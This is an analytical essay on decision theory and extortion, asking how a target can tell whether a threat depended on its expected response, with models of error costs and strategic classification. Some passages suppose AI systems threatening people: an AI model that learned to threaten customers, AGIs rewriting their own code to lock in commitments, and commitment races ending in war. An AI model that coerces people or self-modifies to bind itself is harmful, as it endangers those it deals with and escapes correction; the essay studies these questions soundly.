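# Telling whether a threat depends on how its target was expected to respond

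## Four kinds of adversary and why the difference matters

A threat is an announcement by one party, the adversary, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target does what the adversary demands. Suppose a program has copied a small shipping company's customer records, and a message on the company's servers says the program will publish them at noon on Friday unless the company pays. Paying would cost the company 10 units of money, and publication would cost it 100.

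A company that considers only what happens on Friday will pay, since 10 is less than 100. The case for refusing depends on the earlier decision to start the program. Whoever started it probably had some idea of how the company would react, and might not have bothered if they had expected a flat refusal. A company that reliably refuses would then receive fewer such messages. But refusing protects it only against adversaries whose threats depend on the response they expect. If the adversary would have started the program regardless, refusing gains the company nothing and costs it 90 more than paying. A target, human or artificial, therefore has to tell which kind of adversary it faces.

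### Credibility and dependence

Many threats are not worth carrying out. Suppose publishing the records would help the police find the extortionist. Once the company has refused, publication brings risk but no money, so a calculating extortionist would not publish, and a company that knew this would ignore the message. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to think the harm will follow a refusal. Adversaries can make their threats credible through commitment, which means binding their own later conduct. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), list three ways to do this: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A program that its own author cannot stop is an example of the first.

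A threat of this kind has two stages. At the commitment stage, the adversary binds itself, here by starting the program. At the execution stage, noon on Friday, the harm either happens or does not. Credibility concerns whether the records will come out at the execution stage if the company refuses. Dependence concerns whether the adversary would have started the program at the commitment stage if it had expected a refusal, and a dependence test is any procedure for finding that out.

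Whether a threat is credible is a separate question from whether it depended on how its target was expected to respond. If a bluffer who holds no records wrote to a company only because it looked likely to pay, the threat depended on the company's expected response but isn't credible. An automatic system that sends the same demand to every server it reaches, and always publishes, makes a credible threat without considering how anyone will respond.

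### Why a predictable refuser receives fewer threats

Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree here. Under CDT, an agent takes the act with the best causal consequences, treating predictions that others have already made as fixed because no present act can change them. Under FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent picks the best output for its decision procedure. If someone has predicted the agent by modelling that procedure, the prediction and the act come from the same computation, so the agent counts the effects of both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to a sum although no signal passes between them.

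Their main illustration is a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target, and she has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself, and only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours can. She predicts the target perfectly, and she runs the program and sends a blackmail letter only if she predicts payment. A CDT agent who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays, and the blackmailer sent the letter because she predicted this. An FDT agent compares the whole history in which its decision procedure pays with the one in which it refuses. If the procedure pays, the program runs and the agent loses $1,000, but if it refuses, the program never runs, so the agent refuses and receives no letter.

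The argument still holds if the predictions are sometimes wrong, as long as errors are rare. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusers lose $900 on average against the payers' $1,000, so an FDT agent still refuses. Above 0.1% it pays. (The paper's own example of an error rate at which it pays, 0.011%, looks like a slip for 0.11%.) The threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from the threatened harm, which for the shipping company is 10%. Refusing is therefore the better policy for the company only if refusers receive the threat less than a tenth as often as payers do. If an adversary threatens refusers and payers equally often, an FDT agent that knows this hands over the 10.

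A CDT agent can also see the value of refusing if it decides before the adversary predicts its response. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI system that trades on the stock market and a researcher who has obtained its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each side at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only when quite sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT favors paying. But someone using CDT to decide which trading system to build would build one that refuses, because the design comes before the researcher's prediction and causes it.

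In a variant, the researcher already has the system's original code, and the system can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides. A CDT system declines, because the researcher is studying a copy and the system regards the copy's behavior as outside its control. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

The distinction between adversaries therefore does not matter to every agent. A CDT agent that has already received the threat and has no future encounters to consider needs to know only whether the adversary is credible, and it pays any credible adversary whose price is below the harm. Whether the threat depends on the target's expected response matters to agents that follow FDT and to any agent that sets its policy before the threats arrive.

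### The four adversaries

A responsive threatener would not have made the threat if it had predicted refusal. A blind committer, such as the operator of the automatic system above, made its commitment without regard to how the target would respond. In a malfunctioning system, a fault produces the demand, the harm or both. For example, backup software might misread a damaged license file, display a payment notice and start releasing the records it was supposed to guard. An irrational agent has aims but pursues them badly or inconsistently. It may threaten in a rage, misjudge its chances or want the harm for its own sake.

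| Adversary | Did the threat depend on the predicted response? | Does the harm depend on the actual response? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | Yes | Yes, if the threat is credible |
| Blind committer | No | Yes |
| Malfunctioning system | No | Perhaps not; the harm may follow payment too |
| Irrational agent | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The second column shows whether a habit of refusing could have prevented the threat, and the third shows whether yielding now does any good. Yielding to a malfunctioning system may not help, though people who argue about refusal tend to assume that yielding works. If the backup software releases the records regardless of payment, a company that pays loses 110, the worst possible result. Paying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of publication by more than ten percentage points, and a company that has traced the demand to a fault may have little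 reason to expect that.

Irrational agents fit the table poorly because they can be irrational in deciding to make a threat or in carrying it out. Someone who would take ruinous revenge on a refuser, but who threatens only people likely to pay, is irrational at the execution stage. Their temper makes the threat credible, but they are still a responsive threatener. An overconfident extortionist who thinks everyone pays is also responsive in principle, since they would act differently if they expected refusal, but a target may find it very hard to change the extortionist's prediction. For this purpose, only an agent that would have made the threat while fully expecting refusal belongs with the blind committers.

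The table omits threats that depend on the target's predicted response but involve a harm that does not depend on the actual one. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another exposition of FDT, gives an example called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it is infested and she will not. A homeowner disposed to pay gets the letter only when her house is clean, so paying is evidence that the house is clean, but it has no effect on the termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The target does not need to work out whether this threat depended on her predicted response, because paying would not reduce the harm.

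### Why the execution stage cannot settle the question

Suppose two shipping companies receive the same threat from two copies of the same program. The first extortionist studied the company for a month, concluded that it would pay, and then started the program. If the extortionist had expected a refusal, they would have chosen another target. The second extortionist started the program against every company on a list without thinking about any of them. Neither extortionist can now stop their program, and the two programs respond identically to anything the companies do. Both stop if the company pays and carry out the threat if it doesn't reply, and if one ignores an offer of half the money, so does the other.

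Once a responsive threatener has bound itself irrevocably, it looks just like a blind committer at the execution stage. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer decided to run the program entirely because of a prediction about the target, but whether the running program carries out the threat depends only on whether the money arrives. An engineer who takes the program apart can show that the threat is credible, but not whether it depended on how the target was expected to respond, unless the code also contains evidence of how its author chose the target.

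Useful evidence has to concern the commitment stage. It should show what the adversary knew about the target, whether it forecast the target's response at all, and whether it would have passed over a company that never pays. Even clear evidence may need interpreting, because a calculating adversary can deliberately avoid learning how the target would respond. Conduct at the execution stage is more informative when the adversary can still change course. An extortionist who backs down has at least shown that the threat was not fixed.

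### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, thinks its advice about blackmail is plainly wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines a secret that would ruin you and a blackmailer who wants a single dollar, once. He argues that of course you should pay. People who would refuse are seldom blackmailed, but in his view that is irrelevant to someone who already has been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but fallible, so someone who would refuse can still end up in this position. He also stipulates that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing sends no useful signal. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, takes up a starker version from the blogger omnizoid, in which the chance that the blackmailer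 picks someone who would refuse is one in a googol (10^100).

Defenders of FDT reply that we cannot judge the choice only by the rare case where the prediction failed. If the extortionist in the running example has an error rate of 1%, companies that refuse lose 1 on average, and companies that pay lose 10. But a refuser who actually gets the message loses 100, while a payer loses 10. The two sides can agree on these figures. They disagree about whether to judge the act in the situation at hand or the procedure across every situation in which someone predicts it. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

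Schwarz disputes that refusers come out ahead in general. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to leave behind a second box holding a thousand. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz reverses the reward, so that a demon fills the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original puzzle. FDT agents then do worse, and he sees no reason to think either scenario more far-fetched than the other. The point also applies to threats, because refusers do worse in a world full of blind committers, even if nobody designed that world to penalize them.

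*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a blog post, offers a milder defense of refusal. It starts from the common ground that anyone who can bind themselves in advance against paying such a blackmailer should do so. It then proposes making one general commitment now, to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act. This gives the same practical advice as FDT without claiming that refusing is the rational choice at the moment of the threat. Schwarz can accept much of this. He allows that binding oneself may be rational, and adds that the bound agent later carries out a plan and no longer decides anything.

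He prefers to protect the agent by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak refuses because it would rather suffer the exposure than submit, and blackmailers who know this leave it alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes a similar suggestion for an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, which could publicly alter its own goals so that giving in to blackmail became very bad for it. The paper notes that blackmail is hard to define and that the system might still want to be able to bribe some of its enemies. Pride also doesn't distinguish between adversaries. If the shipping company's directors would feel submission as an extra loss of 95, paying leaves them 105 worse off and they refuse everybody, including the blind committer that no amount of pride could have deterred. An FDT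 agent can treat blackmailers it could deter differently from blind committers, but only if it can tell which it is facing.

Schwarz's example stipulates what kind of blackmailer the target faces. A real refuser doesn't know this, and the arrival of the threat is itself a reason to doubt that the sender is responsive. Suppose the company has a firm reputation for refusing, and that before the message came it thought it equally likely to be targeted by a blind committer or by a responsive threatener with a 1% error rate. The blind committer was certain to send the message and the responsive threatener had a 1% chance of sending it, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that the sender is blind. Those odds alone don't justify paying, because a company that pays on that basis will pay whenever it receives a threat, and a responsive threatener able to predict that would send the message too. The company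 needs evidence that a responsive threatener could not produce merely by sending the threat.

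## Whether a commitment is blind if a calculating agent created it

An extortion program that nobody can stop doesn't predict what the shipping company will do, though its author may have thought mostly about that when writing it. Whether the company faces a blind committer therefore seems to depend on whether the adversary is the program alone or the program and its author together.

### A causal test for agents

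*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem with AI systems, where it is often unclear which part, if any, is pursuing a goal. It proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions given the available information) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water as well as any plug an engineer could choose, but it is not an agent because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

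The rock shows why a good result is poor evidence of a purpose. Kenton and colleagues criticize a rival definition, which counts a system as an agent if citing a goal gives a shorter description of its behavior. They object partly because this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. Similarly, if every company that receives a particular demand pays, the extortionist may have chosen the companies well, or an arbitrary list may have happened to contain only payers.

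Thermostats are a harder case. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so it passes if we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The training process passes, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes. They think a search for goal-directed behavior will often have to include the creation process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

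The definition also depends on when the world changes. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands between two squares on an icy floor that sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 and the mouse has enough trials to find out, it will start going left. This is a pre-policy intervention, because the change comes before the agent settles its policy and the agent knows about it. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has formed its habit, the mouse still goes right. This is a post-policy intervention, and it doesn't show whether the mouse can adapt.

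The dependence test for a threat varies the target's response. Suppose the shipping company had switched from paying to refusing before the extortionist decided anything, and the extortionist had known. If the extortionist would then have left the company alone, they are a responsive threatener. The test requires a pre-policy intervention like this one, which the company can only imagine by Friday. The only intervention it can still try is switching to refusal while the program is running, which is a post-policy intervention.

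The test for agency needs some adjustment before it can serve as a dependence test. An extortionist who hates the company's directors, and would threaten them whatever the directors were going to do, is a blind committer. But the extortionist is still an agent by this definition, because they would stop if publication no longer hurt anyone. A dependence test therefore has to change only the response the adversary expects and hold everything else fixed.

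Passing the dependence test is necessary for refusal to deter an adversary, but not sufficient, because a responsive threatener who never learns that the company refuses will threaten it anyway.

### Boulders and the people who push them

People who favor refusing threats tend to argue about creation processes using the example of a rock with the word "Threat" written on it, which stands for an adversary whose behavior is completely fixed. Some of them say that a target should treat the rock like any other threatener, whatever is or isn't going on inside it, because people throw more rocks at a target that makes exceptions for rocks.

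The obvious objection is that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder or a charging animal too simple to model anyone's reasoning. But if targets give way to boulders and animals, a calculating adversary gains by resembling one.

Defenders of refusal answer that it matters where the boulder came from. A landslide sends down the same boulders whatever drivers do, so swerving has no bad effect on later landslides. If someone pushed the boulder because drivers swerve, it is a threat, and on this view the driver should not give way. The pusher need not have had this driver in mind, as long as they were counting on some drivers to swerve. The argument has the same form as the one about the thermostat, because the boulder adapts to drivers' behavior only when considered together with the pusher.

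Similarly, a business might send an employee to refuse refunds and give them no authority to discuss terms. The employee cannot respond to what the customer says, but the business chose to withhold that authority, probably because customers who meet such an employee tend to give up.

Looking at a commitment's origins also keeps us from counting too many things as threats. A landlord who warns a tenant to pay or leave would evict a nonpayer even if warnings never worked, to make room for a tenant who pays. Because the landlord does better by evicting than by doing nothing, refusing to pay could not prevent the eviction, so an FDT agent pays the rent.

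The charging animal is a harder case for this view than the boulder. Natural selection may have favored charging in some species because rivals back away. If we count evolution as the creation process, the charge depends on how others responded over many generations. But a single hiker who stands still will not alter that process. So the target's own policy has to be able to influence the process that produced the threat; it isn't enough that somebody's response did.

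Human adversaries can raise the same difficulty. Suppose the extortionist starts the same program against 1,000 companies, each company that pays hands over 10, and the whole scheme costs 500 to run. The scheme is profitable only if more than 50 companies pay. If the shipping company alone becomes a refuser, the extortionist has no reason to change plans unless exactly 51 companies were going to pay. The extortionist is therefore, for practical purposes, a blind committer toward this one company, but a responsive threatener toward the companies as a group.

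Whether the company gains by refusing then depends on how many others refuse with it. If 960 of the 1,000 companies use the same software to decide and that software refuses, at most 40 companies pay and the scheme loses money. An FDT agent inside that software would count this effect, and so would a CDT agent writing the software for all 960, but a CDT agent deciding for one company would not. Similarly, an AI model that learned to make threats because simulated customers gave in, and whose policy was then frozen, would keep threatening real customers who never give in. Only a change in the training could have prevented this.

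### Punishing the decision to become a rock

An adversary might try to escape all this by becoming a rock itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such an adversary is little cause for worry, because a rock-like agent is either stupid, like a real rock, or the creation of something more intelligent, in which case the target is bargaining with the creator.

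A commenter under the post develops this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. The commenter argues that rejecting an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair. If the proposer has since become something that cannot reconsider, the rejection still punishes the decision to become that.

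That is right about where any deterrent effect must fall. But a refusal can deter only if the adversary had some expectation about refusals before it became a rock, and the target's policy helped shape that expectation. The commenter's account assumes that both conditions hold.

The commenter then considers adversaries who hide their origins perfectly. The disguise works only while targets believe the rocks are natural. If most rocks that make demands were once unfair proposers, a target that knows this will suspect every such rock and refuse.

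The conclusion depends on what share of unstoppable demands were made with the target's response in mind. If most come from faulty software, or from people who never considered the response, the same reasoning favors treating a rock of unknown origin as natural. The target also has to learn that share, although adversaries hide the facts it would need to do so. Real landslides can look suspicious too, so a driver who holds course against every boulder of doubtful origin will eventually hit one that nobody pushed.

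The post's author was at first fairly confident that commitments of this kind posed no serious problem, but reported a possibly fatal flaw four days after publishing. Suppose a target refuses rocks in general but yields to any adversary that became a rock before realizing, by simulating the target or otherwise, that the target would make this exception. Nobody can have become such a rock in order to exploit the exception, so making it attracts no additional rocks, and the target avoids the harm. But an adversary can then win by becoming a rock, provided it doesn't know that this wins.

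The exception is coherent. It amounts to applying the dependence test and yielding when the threat did not depend on the target's expected response. But it covers fewer cases than it seems to, because an extortionist who merely guesses that sensible victims will make allowances for unstoppable programs has in effect foreseen the exception, even without simulating anyone.

Repetition narrows it further. The author claims only that the exception adds no rocks in the first round of dealings, but thinks there may be only one round. Suppose ten extortionists start unstoppable programs without considering how anyone will respond, and five get paid. Other criminals may copy those five without understanding why they succeeded. If the first victims had refused, there would have been less success to copy, so the copies depend on how victims respond even though no copier predicted anything.

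The author also wondered how a refusal could influence an adversary too simple to simulate the target. One suggestion is that a complicated mind may rest partly on simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler mind can imagine. This is easy to accept in ordinary cases, since an extortionist who could never reproduce a company board's deliberations can still understand a rule against paying.

### Commitment races

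Calculating agents can have a reason to commit before they know anything about their targets. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who looks likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake. In Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so agents of this sort want to commit early.

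How "early" a commitment is depends on how little the agent has learned about the other side when it commits, not on the time. An agent that already knows of a rival's commitment will adjust to it, so agents are under pressure to commit while ignorant, and commitments made that way can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, the difference between the two formulas locks them into all-out war.

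A commitment of this kind looks as blind as any could, since the agent may have made it before learning that its eventual target existed. But the agent hurried because it expected agents who learned of the commitment later to give way. If it had expected all of them to refuse, it would have had no reason to hurry. Evidence that an adversary knew nothing about the shipping company therefore does not show that the adversary was indifferent to how companies respond, because it may have avoided finding out.

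One objection is that an agent clever enough to be dangerous would not make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the agent has an incentive to commit before it has had time to become wise, and that an AGI can bind itself simply by altering its own code. He claims only that the stakes justify more thought, not that disaster is likely.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an agent doesn't need to rush to commit. According to the post, the agent can think for as long as it likes if it avoids looking at the other side's commitment first, and it runs out of time only if its deliberations become so large that others can no longer follow them. This seems right for an agent that controls what it learns. But thinking carefully about a rival may already involve imagining the rival accurately enough to be pressured by it. The day after publishing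 the post, its author put the chance that the solution works at 75%.

The post also describes a way to limit the damage when commitments clash. Two sides each commit, without looking, to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share x then satisfies x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so each keeps 47%. The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, a side could demand 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% from a timid opponent and 49% from a firm one, no less than it would get with a modest demand.

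Each side therefore loses little in a small clash but much more in a large one. If both sides demand 60% under the same kind of rule, each keeps 20%, and if both demand more than two thirds, neither keeps anything. The scheme relies on each side guessing the other's demand fairly well, which the author expects superintelligent agents to manage.

### The symmetry objection

A target that refuses in order to deter threats must not let the adversary's commitment change its mind, or the adversary could exploit it by committing first. But the refusal works only if the adversary looks at the target's policy and chooses the best response to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a blog post from August 2023, asks why anyone should expect the adversary to do this. The adversary has the same reason to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore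 the adversary's. In the comments, the post's author observes that each side can tell itself that the other will notice its commitment and adapt.

For example, suppose the shipping company's adversary loses 5 if a refusal is followed by publication, because that helps the police. Each pair of figures gives the company's result and then the adversary's.

| | Adversary threatens only if it expects payment | Adversary threatens regardless |
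|---|---|---|
| Company refuses everyone | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| Company pays only adversaries that threaten regardless | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |

In the lower-left cell of the table, the adversary foresees that the company would refuse and leaves it alone. The adversary does best to threaten only likely payers if it is sure that the company refuses everyone, and the company does best to pay if it is sure that the adversary will threaten regardless. Each would like the other to adapt, and if neither does, they get the worst result in the table.

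The company is in a weaker position here than a driver in Chicken. Whichever column the adversary has chosen, refusing everyone never leaves the company better off than the alternative, and it can leave it 90 worse off. Refusing helps only by getting the adversary to choose the left-hand column instead of the right. Under the argument from origins, the company should refuse any adversary that chose the right-hand column in the hope of payment. Against such adversaries, the company is therefore in the top row and faces the same gamble.

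Updateless decision theory doesn't fully remove the problem, though some people hope a better decision theory will. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its information, so learning of a commitment doesn't push it into yielding. This helps against an opponent that adapts. But when two updateless agents meet, neither lets the other's demand affect its own, so they are again playing Chicken simultaneously. The more each expected the other to give way, the more it is tempted to hold firm, and their initial expectations may differ.

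A possible reply is that capable agents will all reason alike, so an agent that chooses a fair policy can expect its counterpart to choose one too. The 2023 post's author doubts that their reasoning will be similar enough. Agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or attend to different evidence, and they may have to bargain well before they become ideal reasoners.

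The objection does not show that refusal fails. The author thinks extreme demands will usually be riskier than fair ones, because fewer agents accept them, and expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Targets may also have an advantage if many of them can coordinate on refusing. These claims about which agents exist and what they expect of each other need their own evidence.

### Who predicts whom

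In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer predicts perfectly, which places her in the left-hand column of the table, so the symmetry never arises and the refuser wins. If instead the target learns of a fixed commitment whose author never formed any expectation about targets, refusing gains nothing. If neither side can predict the other, both are gambling. The case where each side can read the other's program needs a separate analysis.

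Real adversaries rarely fit one of these descriptions exactly, but the descriptions suggest what the shipping company should try to find out about the program's author. A month spent studying the company suggests that the author predicted its response, and the company's own policy could have influenced that prediction. A purchased list of 1,000 addresses suggests an expectation about companies in general, which the company can influence only together with others. If the program escaped from a laboratory test by accident, nobody chose to threaten anyone, so the threat probably didn't depend on any expectation, even if a very calculating person wrote the program.

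An adversary's own account of this is weak evidence. The 2023 post notes, in discussing bargaining between AIs, that it can be especially hard to verify how an agent would have behaved if it had believed something else. An extortionist who says "I would have done this whatever I expected from you" is making this kind of hard-to-verify claim, and has an incentive to make it whether or not it is true.

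## What each kind of mistake costs

An extortionist can lie about why they started the program, so the shipping company has to decide on imperfect evidence. It makes a false concession if it pays a responsive threatener that it mistook for a blind committer, and a false refusal if it refuses a blind committer that it mistook for a responsive threatener. On that Friday the false refusal is worse, because the company loses 100 when it could have lost 10. Over many Fridays false concessions can cost far more, because they affect how many threats arrive.

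### A model of the two errors

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An encounter is any occasion on which an adversary could threaten the company, whether or not it does. A share b of adversaries are blind committers, who always threaten, and the rest are responsive threateners. The company tests every threat, pays if the test labels the sender blind, and refuses otherwise. Paying costs d and always prevents the harm. Every adversary carries out its threat if refused, so the company loses h when it refuses. The test labels a responsive threatener blind with probability α (alpha), the false concession rate, and a blind committer responsive with probability β (beta), the false refusal rate.

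A responsive threatener gains g if the company pays and loses k if it refuses. If it knows α, it threatens only when αg > (1 − α)k, which is the same as α > k/(g + k). This last fraction is the critical false concession rate. Below it, only blind committers threaten, and the company's expected loss per encounter is

b[(1 − β)d + βh].

Above it, the responsive threateners return and add

(1 − b)[αd + (1 − α)h].

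Suppose 5% of adversaries are blind committers, and d = 10, h = 100, g = 10 and k = 5. The critical rate is then 5/15, or one third.

| Policy | α | β | Do responsive threateners threaten? | Expected loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 1 | No | 5 |
| Pay everyone | 1 | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| Sort with a fairly good test | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 1.4 |
| Sort with a lax test | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes | 62.2 |

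Under the fairly good test, the company would pay one responsive threatener in ten, and at those odds none of them try. Under the lax test, they all make threats and account for 95% of encounters. The company refuses 60% of them and suffers the harm each time, so it ends up six times worse off than if it had no test and always paid.

Refusing everyone beats paying everyone here only because blind committers make up less than 10% of adversaries.

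False refusals raise the loss steadily, by 0.045 for each percentage point of β. Even a test that misses 90% of blind committers does slightly better than refusing everyone, as long as α stays low. False concessions don't raise the loss until α passes one third. At that point the company pays just often enough to attract threats, and the loss jumps from 1.4 to its peak of about 68. Further false concessions then reduce the loss, because the company has nobody left to deter and paying is cheaper than refusing.

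The company will rarely know its test's α exactly. Suppose it thinks α is either 0.1 or 0.4. Compared with refusing everyone, using the test saves 3.6 per encounter if α is 0.1 but costs an extra 57.2 if α is 0.4. The company should therefore use the test only if it is at least 94% sure that α is 0.1.

Unclear evidence raises the same problem. Suppose the company can identify 60% of senders of each kind with certainty and learns nothing about the other 40%. If it pays the unclear ones, α is 0.4 and it loses about 61 per encounter, but if it refuses them, β is 0.4 and it loses only 2.3. The answer changes if only 30% are unclear. Paying all of those keeps α just below one third, and the company loses 0.5 instead of 1.85. (It could also pay a random fraction of them.)

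In the first of these cases, a company that insisted on proof before refusing would do very badly. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) reach a related result in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* for a state that suffers cyberattacks and cannot be sure who sent them. The state can weaken deterrence by seeking too much certainty before it retaliates.

The jump is sharp because every responsive threatener in the model has the same g and k. If half of them lost only 1 when refused, their critical rate would be 1/11, and an α of 0.1 would be enough to attract them. The company's loss would be about 45 instead of 1.4. With many kinds of adversary, one large jump becomes a series of smaller ones, and the company has to worry first about the adversaries who lose least when refused.

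### Threats that reach a known refuser

A company that refuses everyone will still receive some threats. Suppose 2% of responsive threateners threaten it by mistake, perhaps because they never heard about its policy. They account for 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 threats per encounter, and blind committers account for 0.05. Blind committers are only 5% of adversaries but make about 72% of the threats (0.05 out of 0.069), because the policy deters most responsive threateners and no blind committers.

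The share of threats that are blind is 72% only while the company doesn't respond to that figure by starting to pay. If nothing else changed, paying would cut its loss from 6.9 per encounter to 0.69. But a company that pays because most threats are blind pays everyone, so every responsive threatener returns once adversaries find out. The blind share then falls to 5%, and the company loses 10 per encounter.

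Political scientists ran into a similar problem when they tried to measure whether deterrence works. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) separates general deterrence, which discourages a state from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop it from attacking after it has made one. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another against attack, and counted 34 successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the 58 as genuine cases and found at most two successes.

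Fearon's explanation is that challengers choose their crises. A challenger that goes ahead when it already expects the defender to fight must want the prize badly, so the defender's warnings tend to fail in the crises where they are most credible. Lebow and Stein discarded cases in which the threats were not very credible, which made failure more common among the cases that remained.

The shipping company could make the same error with its own files. The files don't include the threats that its reputation prevented, so if it looks up every threat it ever refused, it will find that most ended in publication, and it may decide that refusing doesn't work.

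New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of the eight Americans, whose government refuses to pay. This is strong evidence that refusing to pay endangers people who have already been kidnapped, but it doesn't show how many kidnappings the policy prevented.

### Camouflage

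α depends on the threatener as well as the test, because a responsive threatener can change the evidence the test uses. The relevant α is therefore the one adversaries can achieve when they try to fool the test. The extortionist, for example, can delete their notes on the company, add a few random firms to the list of recipients, or make the program look like an experiment that escaped.

Suppose a disguise costs c and raises the false concession rate from α to α′. A responsive threatener will then threaten if α′ > (k + c)/(g + k). With the earlier numbers, suppose α is 0.1 against adversaries who make no effort to disguise themselves, and a disguise that costs 2 raises the rate to 0.5. The critical rate with the disguise is 7/15, or about 47%, so the extortionist buys the disguise and threatens. The company loses about 54 per encounter instead of 1.4. The company would be safe only if the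 disguise cost at least 2.5.

This makes past cases a poor guide to α. If the company checks its test against old threats whose senders had never heard of the test, it learns how well the test works against people who weren't trying to fool it.

Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies this problem for lenders, schools and employers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could use this to choose its pupils, but once parents knew, they could buy books and leave them unread. The paper's model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant then alters their own features if this changes the verdict and costs less than the verdict is worth. Jury scores a point only if the verdict fits the features Contestant started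 with, so a good rule anticipates the alterations.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. They assumed that changing some features makes a message less useful to the spammer. If a message exists to spread a link to malware, for example, removing the link defeats its purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the classifier only slightly.

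The shipping company should look for evidence with the same property. Blind committers threaten companies that never pay as readily as those that do. An extortionist can write "this program cannot be stopped and I don't care who you are" without losing anything, but to pass for a blind committer, they must also threaten known refusers and lose 5 each time.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation hurts the rule-maker only when the person who gets approved should have been rejected. An applicant who deserved approval and altered their features to get it still receives the right verdict. So for the company, disguises increase false concessions but not false refusals.

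The company's countermeasures can increase false refusals, though. When a lender raises its standards to keep out fakers, creditworthy applicants can often still qualify, but they have to make an extra effort. A blind committer won't make that effort, because it doesn't consider how the company will respond. A stricter test therefore misses more blind committers, and the company bears the resulting harm.

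The company could investigate some of the senders who pass the test instead of making the test stricter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a lender who can audit applicants' claims. In their example, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and being caught faking is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught loses 2. Earning a real credential costs 0.6 and inventing some assets costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4, which they call the rent. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the applicant invents the assets. If it detects 40%, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the applicant earns the credential. They show that, in general, audits deter faking exactly when the chance of detection multiplied by the faker's loss if caught is at least as large as the rent.

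The critical false concession rate is a version of the same condition. Suppose a disguise costs 2 and fools the test unless an investigation exposes it, in which case the company refuses. The extortionist gains 10 if the disguise works and loses 5 if it is exposed, a difference of 15, and the rent is 10 − 2 = 8. The company must therefore expose at least 8/15 of disguises, so α is at most 7/15, as before.

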